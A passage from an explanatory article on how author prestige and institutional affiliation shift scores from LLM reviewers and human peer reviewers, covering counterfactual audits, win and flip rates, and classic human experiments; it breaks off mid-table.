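# How author prestige and institutional affiliation affect language models that review research papers

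## How a reviewer learns who wrote a paper, and how the effect is measured

In peer review, independent experts judge research before a journal or conference publishes it. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of this work. An LLM reviewer is a model asked to score a research paper, comment on it or recommend a decision. Prestige bias means judging the same work more favourably because its author or institution has high standing. Human reviewers have shown this bias, and LLMs learn from text that people wrote, so researchers have begun to test LLM reviewers for it. They usually send a model the same paper many times and change only the author's name or affiliation (the university, laboratory or company listed beside the name).

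### What a reviewer sees

At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, each paper goes to about four reviewers, who each fill in a form. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the form, which asks for a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors, and scores from 1 to 10. At most such conferences, a more senior researcher, the area chair, then weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reproduces part of the reviewer guidance from another conference, NeurIPS. Reviewers there have to judge whether the work is technically sound, whether evidence supports the claims, and whether an expert could reproduce the results from the text, all of which they can do without knowing where the authors work.

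Venues differ in whether they show reviewers who wrote a paper. In single-blind review, the reviewer sees who the authors are, but the authors don't see who the reviewers are. Double-blind review hides each side's identity from the other. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American national standard, calls these "single anonymized" and "double anonymized" because some people find "blind" ableist, but most research on LLM reviewers still uses the older terms. In both systems, the editor who makes the decision sees everyone's identity. Only "triple anonymized" review also hides the authors' identities from the editor.

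A model can get information about a paper's authors from the text in its prompt, from any web search it can run, and from what it retained in training. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical single-blind prompt. It first tells the model to review for a top machine-learning conference, to be "extremely selective and critical", and to assess novelty and significance, rigour, the experiments and the writing. It then gives the paper's title, one author's name and affiliation, the abstract and the full text. The model returns strengths, weaknesses, suggestions, an overall rating from 1 to 10 and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. For the anonymous version, the experimenter deletes the author line.

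### How far LLM reviewing has spread

The largest official deployment so far was at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, produced all the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper. The system used five separate passes to check each paper for problems in its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

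That design left few ways for author prestige to affect the reviews or the decisions. AAAI-26 was double-blind, and the organisers had the system give no scores or recommendations. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey about the AI reviews said the review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Still, the organisers found several submissions that revealed their authors through acknowledgements or links to public websites. The pass on significance also had a web search tool, with instructions to disregard preprints (papers that authors post before review, normally under their own names).

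At ICLR 2025, an LLM wrote suggestions for improving vague, mistaken or unprofessional comments in reviews that people had submitted, but it wrote no reviews itself. Thakkar and colleagues ran this as a randomised trial, in which the system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, sent feedback on 18,946 reviews. Reviewers then revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group.

Unofficial use is harder to see. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) assigned its 2026 reviewers either to a ban on LLMs or to a policy that allowed help with understanding papers and polishing prose. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed participants afterwards. Of the reviewers under the ban, 22.5% said they had used an LLM anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. NeurIPS designed an experiment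 for 2026 that logs consenting reviewers' prompts and the LLM's responses, which should show how reviewers use LLMs more accurately than a survey can. Private use probably matters most for prestige bias, because a reviewer for a single-blind journal who gives a chatbot the whole manuscript also gives it the authors' names and affiliations, and may well ask for a verdict.

Using AI reviewers is increasingly tempting because their reviews have become good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews by well-paid human experts, covering 124 papers. A second AI model and former editors of major journals, without knowing which reviews were AI-written, judged the AI reviews better. The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims. All the manuscripts were anonymous, so the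 study doesn't show how the same model would treat a paper by a famous author.

Good comments do not guarantee sensible scores, either. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a test of six older OpenAI models on 137 anonymous papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

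### The counterfactual audit

In a counterfactual audit, researchers submit the same paper repeatedly and change one detail. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method from studies of hiring, in which investigators send employers job applications that vary cues such as the applicant's name and count the callbacks.

Experimenters start with a set of papers. Howell and colleagues used ten recent articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. The experimenters then remove the real authors' names, but this is not always enough to hide who wrote a paper. GPT-4o-mini, the 2024 OpenAI model that Howell and colleagues audited, correctly identified who wrote six of the ten articles from the text alone, so the team altered titles and abstracts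 until the model no longer could.

Experimenters then invent authors and choose institutions. Howell and colleagues matched Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with California State University, Stanislaus, so that region stays roughly constant while prestige changes. They paired each of their 40 invented names with all four universities. The model reviews the same text under each author line, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The experimenters then compare the scores for each paper, so a difference between them cannot come from the paper's quality.

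When two details about an author change together, the measured effect can come from either one. Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched their invented names to each institution's country, so their comparison of ETH Zurich with the University of Lagos also changes the author's apparent nationality. Some of the apparent response to prestige may therefore be a response to country. Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing every name with every institution.

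This is much easier with a model than with people. An employer would notice receiving the same CV several times, and a human reviewer cannot read the same paper afresh a second time, so trials on people have to compare different reviewers or different papers. A model called through an API keeps no memory between requests unless the developer supplies it. Howell and colleagues could therefore submit each article under every combination of 40 names and 4 universities, 50 times each. That makes 8,000 submissions per article for each of their five questions. Including the anonymous versions, they collected 402,500 responses.

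The volume of data makes the estimates precise for those ten articles and that one model, but it doesn't make the articles representative of science as a whole. A later model may also behave differently on the same texts.

### Mean shift, win rate and flip rate

Researchers report the outcome of an audit in three main ways, and the figures can give quite different impressions of one experiment.

The mean shift is the average change in score when the detail changes. For affiliation, it is each paper's score under the more prestigious affiliation minus its score under the less prestigious one, averaged over all papers. It is measured in points on the reviewer's scale, so it is easy to compare with the gap between a weak paper and a strong one. But it doesn't show how the change is distributed across papers. A mean shift of 0.2 could mean that every paper gained 0.2 points, or that one paper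 in five gained a whole point and the rest gained nothing.

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which one version scores higher. Suppose an audit makes 100 paired comparisons, and the prestigious version wins 25, loses 7 and ties 68. There are two correct ways to describe this result. If ties are excluded, the prestigious version wins 25 of 32 pairs, or 78%, which makes the bias sound large. If ties are included, its net advantage is 18 in 100, and in most pairs the affiliation made no difference to the score.

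Real results look much like this. In the audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated accepted papers higher under a top-ranked institution in 25.2% of comparisons and lower in 7.4%, with 67.4% tied. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, had 4.3% wins, 1.5% losses and 94.2% ties. Without the ties the two models look alike, at 77% and 74% of decided pairs. With them, Gemini's net advantage for the top-ranked institutions is about 18 in 100 and Ministral's is about 3. (Ties are this common partly because the models write down whole numbers. A soft rating, which averages over the probabilities of all possible scores, breaks most of them.)

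A win rate also leaves out the size of the score differences. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, if every win and every loss is worth one point, the mean shift is 0.18 points in favour of prestige. If each win is worth one point but each loss is worth four, the prestigious version gains 25 points and loses 28, so the mean shift is slightly negative although the win rate is still 78%. Such a lopsided case is unlikely, but a reader who has only the win rate cannot rule it out.

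The flip rate is the share of papers whose accept or reject decision changes when the detail changes. Authors care about this measure most, and it depends heavily on the acceptance threshold. A one-point gain can get a paper accepted if it was just below the threshold, but not if it was far below. A model that accepts nearly every paper, like four of those in Verma's test, will produce few flips even if its scores change a lot.

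Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how often adding an affiliation to an anonymous paper changed a model's decision to accept or reject it. They scored the papers with no author details, used ICLR's 31.7% acceptance rate to set a cut-off, and kept the same cut-off after adding an affiliation. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, adding a lower-ranked institution turned 17.5% of accepted papers into rejections, while adding a top-ranked one did so for 10.3%. Much of the change came from adding any author line, and only the gap of about 7 percentage points was linked to prestige.

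### Separating reward, penalty and chance

The anonymous version also shows whether a famous affiliation raises the score or an obscure one lowers it. Suppose a paper scores 6.4 under a famous university and 6.0 under an obscure one. If the anonymous version scores 6.0, the famous affiliation raised the score. If it scores 6.4, the obscure affiliation lowered it. The gap between the two affiliations is 0.4 in both cases, so an audit without an anonymous version cannot tell them apart.

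Chance also complicates the measurement, because LLMs normally pick each next word at random from a range of likely ones. The same prompt can give a paper a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next, so comparing two identical versions will still produce some wins and some losses, in roughly equal numbers. Repeated runs show how large this variation is, which is why Howell and colleagues ran every author profile 50 times, and the anonymous version of each article 50 times per question.

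If each of the 32 decided pairs in the worked example were a fair coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would turn up about twice in a thousand tries. This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but in practice they often overlap. Macharla Vasu and colleagues made 256 comparisons for each paper from only 32 author profiles, so a single unusually harsh review is counted in many of them.

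They also had the models give their most probable answer each time, which removes most of the run-to-run variation but not a model's sensitivity to irrelevant wording. One university's name might nudge a score for reasons unrelated to its standing, and running the same prompt again would only reproduce the nudge. Using several institutions on each side guards against this. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had eight, but Howell and colleagues had two, so a peculiarity of Harvard or Stanford could more easily be mistaken for a general effect of prestige.

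## Experiments on human reviewers

Papers from well-known departments do better in peer review, but that alone is weak evidence of bias. Between 1948 and 1956, *The Physical Review* accepted 91% of papers from physicists in the leading departments and 72% of those from other universities, according to a study cited in Snodgrass's (2006) research survey, *Single- Versus Double-Blind Reviewing*. Reviewers may have favoured the leading departments, or those departments may have written better papers. In *Personal attributes of authors and reviewers*, Walker, Barros and colleagues (2015) found that the author's institution had a moderate to large effect on the outcome in more recent data from an open-access publisher and several computer-science conferences, but their method also could not distinguish merit from a bias that all reviewers share.

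Experiments get around this by giving the same paper to several reviewers and varying what they can see about its author.

### A Nobel laureate and an unknown co-author

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's fame affects peer review. It used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so the experiment varied the author's fame but not the affiliation. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

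An editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some invitations named Smith, some named Inoua and the rest named no one. Reviewers who accepted an anonymous invitation then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or no one, and no reviewer saw both names.

The main comparison uses the 313 reports that followed anonymous invitations. When the manuscript named Smith, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it named no one and 65% when it named Inoua. The share recommending acceptance or minor revision was 59% for Smith, 24% for the anonymous paper and 10% for Inoua. A first-round rejection matters a great deal at this journal because, historically, 93% of papers that received a request for revisions were published.

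Compared with the anonymous version, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by about 26 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by about 17. Smith's name also raised the ratings on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Inoua's name significantly lowered the ratings on three of the six.

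Loyalty to Smith is an unlikely explanation. Few of the reviewers could have known Smith personally, and none could win favour with a report because Smith would receive it anonymously. Huber and colleagues think that reviewers who knew Smith's earlier work assumed, consciously or not, that this paper was good too.

The name also affected who agreed to review. Of the researchers who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named no one and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. But reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua judged the paper less harshly than those who first saw the name on the manuscript. This self-selection offset part of the penalty, and what remained was no longer statistically significant. An unknown author may therefore lose less than 17 points at a journal that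 names authors in its invitations. LLM reviewers don't choose which papers to review, so it is better to compare them with the human reviewers who received anonymous invitations.

All of these figures are based on reviews of one paper in one field, with one pair of authors. The two authors also differed in prestige about as much as two academics can. About half the reviewers rejected the anonymous version, so a name could shift the verdict in either direction. A name might have had much less effect on the verdict for a clearly excellent or hopeless paper.

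### Hiding names at a working conference

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, tested the effect of prestige on reviews across the whole of WSDM, a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. The organisers randomly split the reviewers into a group that could see authors' names and affiliations and a group that could not, then assigned two reviewers from each group to each of the 500 papers.

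Tomkins and colleagues report their main results as odds multipliers. The odds of a positive review are the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one, and the multiplier is the factor by which those odds rise when a paper has a given feature. The team estimated the multipliers for single-blind reviewers, adjusting for how double-blind reviewers had judged the same paper.

| Feature of the paper | Papers | Odds multiplier | 95% interval |
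|---|---|---|---|
| A famous author (at least 3 earlier WSDM papers and 100 publications) | 81 | 1.63 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| An author at a top-50 computer-science university | 135 | 1.58 | 1.1 to 2.3 |
| An author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook | 90 | 2.10 | 1.3 to 3.4 |

If a paper has a 50% chance of a positive review, an odds multiplier of 1.63 raises it to 62%, and one of 2.10 raises it to 68%. The intervals are wide, and the lower ends of the first two are close to 1, the value for no effect. The two groups gave similar average scores, so seeing names did not make reviewers more generous overall.

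The reviewers' choice of papers also complicates this result. Before the organisers assigned papers, reviewers bid for the ones they wanted. Single-blind reviewers, who could see authors' names, bid for 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for double-blind reviewers, and leaned slightly towards papers from top universities and companies. They may therefore have bid for a paper because the author's earlier work interested them, whereas double-blind reviewers could choose only by topic.

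The adjustment for quality is also imperfect because it relies on two double-blind reviewers per paper, and their opinions had a correlation of only 0.38. If papers from top companies really are better on average, a measure this noisy will capture only part of the difference, and the multipliers could overstate the bias by including the rest. Other features of the design could have made the bias look smaller. The PDFs were anonymous for everyone, so single-blind reviewers saw the names only in the reviewing software, and some double-blind reviewers may have guessed who the authors were. The experiment also stopped before the reviewers discussed the papers, so it measured scores, not final acceptances.

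A later conference experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), found a similar bias. It compared single-blind and double-blind reviews of the same 530 submissions, and single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. The two systems agreed on only 40% of the top-rated submissions, but part of that disagreement was noise, because reviewers differ a lot even when they have the same information.

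### A manuscript with planted errors

In 2016 Kanu Okike, a physician in Hawaii, and colleagues used a fake manuscript to test whether author prestige affects peer review in medicine. It described a study of communication and safety during surgery and contained five subtle errors. The journal *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it to reviewers, 119 of whom completed a review. For 62 of them, the manuscript listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. The other 57 saw no author names.

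In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016), Okike said that the rate of recommended acceptance was 19 percentage points higher when reviewers saw the authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues list the same result as a log odds ratio of 1.136, meaning that the names multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by about 3.1. Recommendation rates of about 87% with names and 68% without would produce both figures. Reviewers who saw the names also gave ratings about one point higher on a ten-point scale, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of eight categories.

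Both groups found fewer than one of the five errors on average. The reviewers who saw famous names rated the methods more highly but did not catch fewer errors. Because both groups found so few, the experiment is a weak test of whether prestige makes reviewers less careful.

The study had no version with an obscure author, so it measured only how much an author's fame helped. Okike also told Retraction Watch that several earlier randomised trials in medicine had found no such bias.

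### Resubmitted articles and an economics journal

*Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (Peters and Ceci, 1982) reports the most famous experiment in this field, and one of the hardest to interpret. Peters and Ceci took twelve published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential, and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of the twelve. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, often citing "serious methodological flaws", and 16 of the 18 referees advised against publication.

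Nobody resubmitted the same articles under the original authors' names, so there is no comparison group. These journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, pointed out that one acceptance in nine is not significantly different from the usual rate of one in five. If each of the nine papers had an independent 20% chance, at most one would be accepted about 44% of the time. On that reading, acceptance was close to random, and a paper's earlier acceptance did not improve its chances when it was resubmitted.

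Armstrong nevertheless thought that bias against unknown authors and institutions was the better explanation. The possibility that the work had become outdated does not explain the rejections well, because no paper was rejected for adding nothing new. But some of the invented institutions may have sounded dubious as well as obscure. Armstrong noticed that the one accepted paper carried the name of a real university, the University of North Dakota, though another journal rejected a different paper under that name. He called for repeating the experiment at journals that hide authors' names, where status could not explain any rejections.

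*The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports an experiment on nearly 1,500 papers at the *American Economic Review*. For two years, the journal removed the author's name and affiliation from every other paper that arrived, and the remaining papers served as a comparison group. Referees were more critical when they didn't know who the author was, and acceptance rates were lower.

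Hiding names made little difference to authors at the top-ranked universities, or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at universities ranked just below the top, and those outside academia, did worse when referees could not see who they were. For some of these groups, Snodgrass reports, the acceptance rate fell by more than 7 percentage points. He suggests that these papers are borderline cases, where editors most need to use judgement. If so, a little extra credit for who wrote them would change the decision more often than it would for papers that were clearly going to be accepted or rejected.

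### Abstracts with a university's name attached

The best evidence against a large effect of affiliation comes from *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* (Nielsen and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked 4,147 scientists in astronomy, cardiology, materials science, political science, psychology and public health to rate one abstract each. Scientists in the same field read the same abstract, but its author appeared to work at a leading American university such as Harvard or MIT, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country.

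The scientists rated the abstract's originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20. They also said whether they would open the full paper and whether they would choose it for a selective conference. Across all six fields, the 99% confidence intervals for the effects of institution and country on the total score ran from −0.26 to 0.28 points, which is at most about a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction.

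In the analyses by field, 2 of 36 comparisons were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance. In one of the two, political scientists were less likely to pick the abstract for a conference when it came from a high-status American university, the opposite of prestige bias.

The study by Nielsen and colleagues is much larger than the others and its estimate is precise, but it tested a mild version of the problem, in which nothing depended on the answers. Only about 7% of the scientists contacted completed the survey, and those most prone to status bias may have been less willing to take part. Some may also have guessed the purpose on seeing a name like Harvard, although each person rated only one abstract. The researchers add that even a small bias could matter if it accumulates over a career.

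### Why the results differ

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the strength of the prestige cue. The two experiments with the most eminent authors produced similar effects when expressed as odds ratios. Compared with anonymity, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding rejection by about 3.2, and the names of the two past presidents in Okike's study multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by about 3.1. The WSDM experiment used a much looser definition of a famous author, and its multiplier was 1.63.

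Affiliation, which Howell and colleagues changed in their audit of GPT-4o-mini, has affected people less consistently. The WSDM multiplier for a top university was 1.58, but Tomkins and colleagues calculated an equivalent figure of 1.02 from Blank's experiment, which is almost no effect. A university's name is a weaker cue than a famous person's because it covers thousands of researchers of varying ability. Inattention to affiliation doesn't explain the null result in Nielsen and colleagues' survey of abstracts, because the effect was still close to zero when they analyzed only participants who could correctly answer a question about the author's affiliation or country.

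An author's name might also matter more when the text is short, because the reviewer has less to weigh against it. Snodgrass describes a study of the *Journal of Pediatrics* in which reviewers were less likely to recommend brief reports from lower-ranked institutions, but institutional rank made no significant difference for full-length papers. That study did not control for quality, however, and shorter texts did not consistently produce larger effects across the experiments. Huber's and Okike's experiments found large effects with full manuscripts, while the survey found almost none with abstracts.

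Author identity can affect reviews of short texts when the decision is real. *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (Uchida, 2025) studied 657 submissions, each judged from a 300-word abstract and a two-page summary by two reviewers who saw the applicant's name and two who did not. Hiding names helped early-career applicants and those from institutions outside the top 20. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (Ross et al., 2006) compared the years before and after the American Heart Association began hiding names and institutions on abstracts submitted to its annual meeting. Prestigious American institutions had a larger advantage when reviewers could see where the authors worked. The survey's null result may therefore be due more to its lack of consequences than to the shortness of its abstracts. But real decisions don't always produce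 an effect, as the results for top-ranked universities in Blank's experiment show.

Differences between fields are harder to assess because the large effects come from experiments in finance and orthopaedic surgery, which also used more famous authors than the rest. Of these studies, only the survey of abstracts applied one method across several fields, and it found no consistent bias in any of them.

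The results cannot be combined into a single human benchmark, so the table gives each effect in the units of the original study, with the weaker cues towards the bottom.

| Study | What reviewers saw | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | Nobel laureate, no name or unknown author on one finance paper | 23%, 48% and 65% recommended rejection |
| Okike and colleagues | Two eminent surgeons or no names on one manuscript | 19 percentage points more recommended acceptance with names; ratings about 1 point in 10 higher |
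| Tomkins and colleagues | Names and affiliations shown or hidden, 500 conference papers | Odds of a positive review multiplied by 1.63 (famous author), 1.58 (top university) and 2.10 (top company) |
| Peters and Ceci | Invented authors and institutions on published articles | 8 of 9 rejected, with no comparison group |
| Blank | Names and affiliations shown or hidden at an economics journal | Acceptance more than 7 percentage points higher with names for some middle groups; little change at the top or bottom |
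| Nielsen and colleagues | Higher- or lower-status university on one abstract | Between −0.26 and 0.28 points on a scale from 4 to 20 |

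## Changing the affiliation on complete papers

In the experiments on people, a famous author's name often changed the verdict, while a university's name had smaller and less consistent effects. Two audits have tested in detail how language models respond to a university's name on a complete paper. In both, a more prestigious affiliation raised the average score slightly. It is less certain how often this increase changes a decision, or how much of it comes from prestige rather than something correlated with prestige, such as the author's country.

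### GPT-4o-mini as editor and reviewer

Howell and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini assess each article in two roles. As the editor of a general science journal, it scored the article from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it, meaning reject it without sending it to reviewers. As a specialist reviewer, it scored the article again, wrote comments, and recommended for or against rejection. The team asked each of the five questions in a separate prompt, so a low score could not influence the decision that followed. The reviewer's prompts also included abstracts of recent articles from the same field to show the model the journal's usual standard.

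These are the simple averages for each kind of author line:

| Outcome | No author named | Bridgewater State or Stanislaus | Harvard or Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor's score | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.5 |
| Editor's desk rejections | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Reviewer's score | 71.8 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Reviewer's recommendations to reject | 8.2% | 6.9% | 6.4% |

Papers scored 0.8 points lower with the editor and 0.4 points lower with the reviewer when they listed the less prestigious universities. In the team's regression, which adjusts for the author's apparent gender and race and for differences between the articles, the reductions are about 1.0% and 0.6%. Both are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation, a measure of how much scores normally vary, was 10.4 points for the editor and 7.5 for the reviewer, so affiliation moved the scores by about 0.08 and 0.05 standard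 deviations. Nielsen and colleagues could not rule out a bias of that size in the scientists they surveyed, so GPT-4o-mini may be no more biased than those scientists. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers assess the same articles, so they cannot say whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than a person's.

Affiliation had almost no effect on desk rejections. The model desk-rejected none of the seven articles in the physical and social sciences, and its desk-rejection rate for the three biology articles barely changed with the author line. This suggests that it rejected one of the three almost every time and the other two almost never, so few decisions were close enough for the affiliation to change.

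The less prestigious affiliations raised the reviewer's rejection rate by 0.5 percentage points, but almost all of the increase came from the same three biology articles. Their rejection rate rose by 1.6 points, which averages to about 0.5 across all ten articles. The reviewer hardly ever recommended rejecting the other seven, whoever the author was.

### Which results survive correction

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on the separate fields. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 1 − 0.95<sup>65</sup>, or about 96%.

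The team therefore used the Holm correction, which ranks the p-values (the probabilities of getting such a result by chance) from smallest to largest. With 65 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/65, the next below 0.05/64, and so on. Once one result misses its threshold, all those after it fail too.

The drop in the editor's score remained significant after correction in every field, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. The drop in the reviewer's score remained significant only in the physical sciences, where it was 0.5%. In biology the reviewer's score fell by 1.1%, but the drop varied more and narrowly missed significance (corrected p = 0.058). The rise in biology rejections was not significant even before correction (p = 0.062).

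Rejections rose by 0.5 points overall, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.045. If the team had corrected for its five outcomes, this p-value would have ranked third and needed to be below about 0.017 to be significant. The rise is therefore weak evidence that affiliation changes the model's recommendations.

Howell and colleagues tentatively suggest that a rejection penalty might appear in biology because biological research depends on well-equipped laboratories, which makes an affiliation stronger evidence of what the researchers could do. Three articles are too few to test this idea. The idea also doesn't explain why the editor's score dropped most in the social sciences.

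One of the gender results also remained significant after correction. The reviewer recommended rejection 0.6 percentage points more often for women than for men at the less prestigious universities, but 1.0 points less often for women at Harvard and Stanford. Neither gap is reliable on its own after correction, but the 1.6-point difference between them is (corrected p = 0.013). The reviewer's scores followed the same pattern. At the elite universities, the reviewer recommended rejection 1.2 points more often for Black authors than for white authors, but the p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.914 after correction, so this could easily be chance.

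The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the small number of articles. The regression accounts for differences in quality between articles, but its margins of error don't account for differences in how much affiliation matters for each article. Even the results that remain significant after the correction might therefore not hold for another ten articles.

### Why any named author did better than none

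In the regression, the reviewer rejected articles by a white man at Harvard or Stanford 1.7 percentage points less often than anonymous articles. The regression has separate terms for lower prestige, women and other ethnic groups. Without these adjustments, the reviewer rejected named articles 1.5 points less often than anonymous ones.

Howell and colleagues took the drop as a sign that status affects the decision in some way other than through the paper's perceived quality. They did not test the cause, and status doesn't explain the pattern well, because authors at Bridgewater State and Stanislaus were also rejected less often than anonymous authors (6.9% against 8.2%). Perhaps a manuscript with an author line looks more like the finished papers in the model's training data, but no experiment has tested that either.

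The drop may also be due to chance. The team collected 80,000 named responses to this question but only 500 anonymous ones. The anonymous rejection rate of 8.2% amounts to 41 rejections, and the named rate would have produced about 33. The effect therefore depends on seven or eight extra rejections, and a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of 0.22.

The regression made the drop look much more certain because it grouped the responses by author name and based the margin of error on how much the results varied between groups. All 500 anonymous responses formed a single group, so their random variation added almost nothing to the margin of error.

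### How the 2026 revision softened the claim

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, emphasized rejection much more. Its abstract reported a "strong and consistent" prestige bias and said that papers from less prestigious institutions faced a "significantly higher risk of rejection". It also said that naming an author lowered the rate from 6.7% to 5.0%, or by about a quarter. But 6.7% was the average across all responses, and the rate for anonymous papers was 8.2%.

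The August 2026 revision added the corrections for multiple tests and reduced the estimated drop in the editor's score from 1.6% to 1.0%. It calls the rejection effects "mostly fragile to correction" and treats the lower quality scores as the main finding. Anyone who cites the original abstract will therefore overstate the evidence that affiliation changes decisions.

### Nine models on conference submissions

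Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested many more papers, institutions and models. They used 252 ICLR 2025 submissions, twelve from each of 21 subfields, and nine models released in 2024 and early 2025. The stronger-ranked institutions were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Cambridge, ETH Zurich, TU Munich, Peking, Tsinghua and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The weaker-ranked ones were Savannah State and Texas A&M–Kingsville in the United States, Rostock in Germany, Henan in China, Dong A in Vietnam, Gondar in Ethiopia, Lagos in Nigeria and Midlands State in Zimbabwe.

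The table shows how often each model gave a rejected submission a higher hard rating (the whole number it writes) when the paper listed a stronger-ranked institution, and how often it did so when the paper listed a weaker-ranked one. The net advantage is the first figure minus the second. The last column gives the net advantage for accepted submissions.

| Model | Stronger higher | Weaker higher | Tied | Net advantage, rejected papers | Net advantage, accepted papers |
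|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| Mistral Small 22B | 14.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% | 9.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% | 8.7 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 14.0% | 10.7% | 75.4% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
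| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 2.8% | 92.3% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

All nine models favoured the stronger-ranked institutions, but by very different amounts. For accepted papers, the two Llama models from Meta showed almost no preference in their written scores. (Their soft ratings, which use the probabilities behind the score, show a clearer one.)

A model can also be sensitive to the author line without being very biased. The smaller DeepSeek model changed its score in about a quarter of comparisons, but it favoured the weaker-ranked institution nearly as often as the stronger-ranked one. Llama 3.1 70B changed its score in only 5% of comparisons, mostly in favour of the stronger-ranked institution. On rejected papers, both models gave stronger-ranked institutions about the same net advantage.

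Because the comparisons for each paper overlap, the team also ran a significance test that counts each paper once. The published figures correspond to GPT-4o-mini favouring the stronger-ranked institutions on 81 of the 86 papers that weren't tied, and Llama 3.1 70B doing so on 19 of 21. The smaller DeepSeek model had the most even split, but it still favoured those institutions on 64.5% of the papers that weren't tied. Each of the nine results is very unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged across the models, stronger-ranked institutions had a net advantage in all 21 subfields.

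Both audits included GPT-4o-mini, so we can roughly compare their results. In the examples that Macharla Vasu and colleagues print, most score changes are one point. If that is typical, a net advantage of 9 in 100 is a mean shift of about 0.09 points on their ten-point scale. Howell and colleagues found shifts of 0.4 and 0.8 points out of 100, which equal 0.04 and 0.08 points out of ten. The two teams therefore found similarly small shifts in the same model, though they used different papers, prompts and universities. By the same reasoning, Gemini's shift would be nearly 0.2 points.

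### How many decisions changed

Macharla Vasu and colleagues reported flip rates for four of the models, each compared with its decisions on the anonymous papers.

| Model | Accept to reject, stronger | Accept to reject, weaker | Reject to accept, stronger | Reject to accept, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.0% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.3% | 3.2% |
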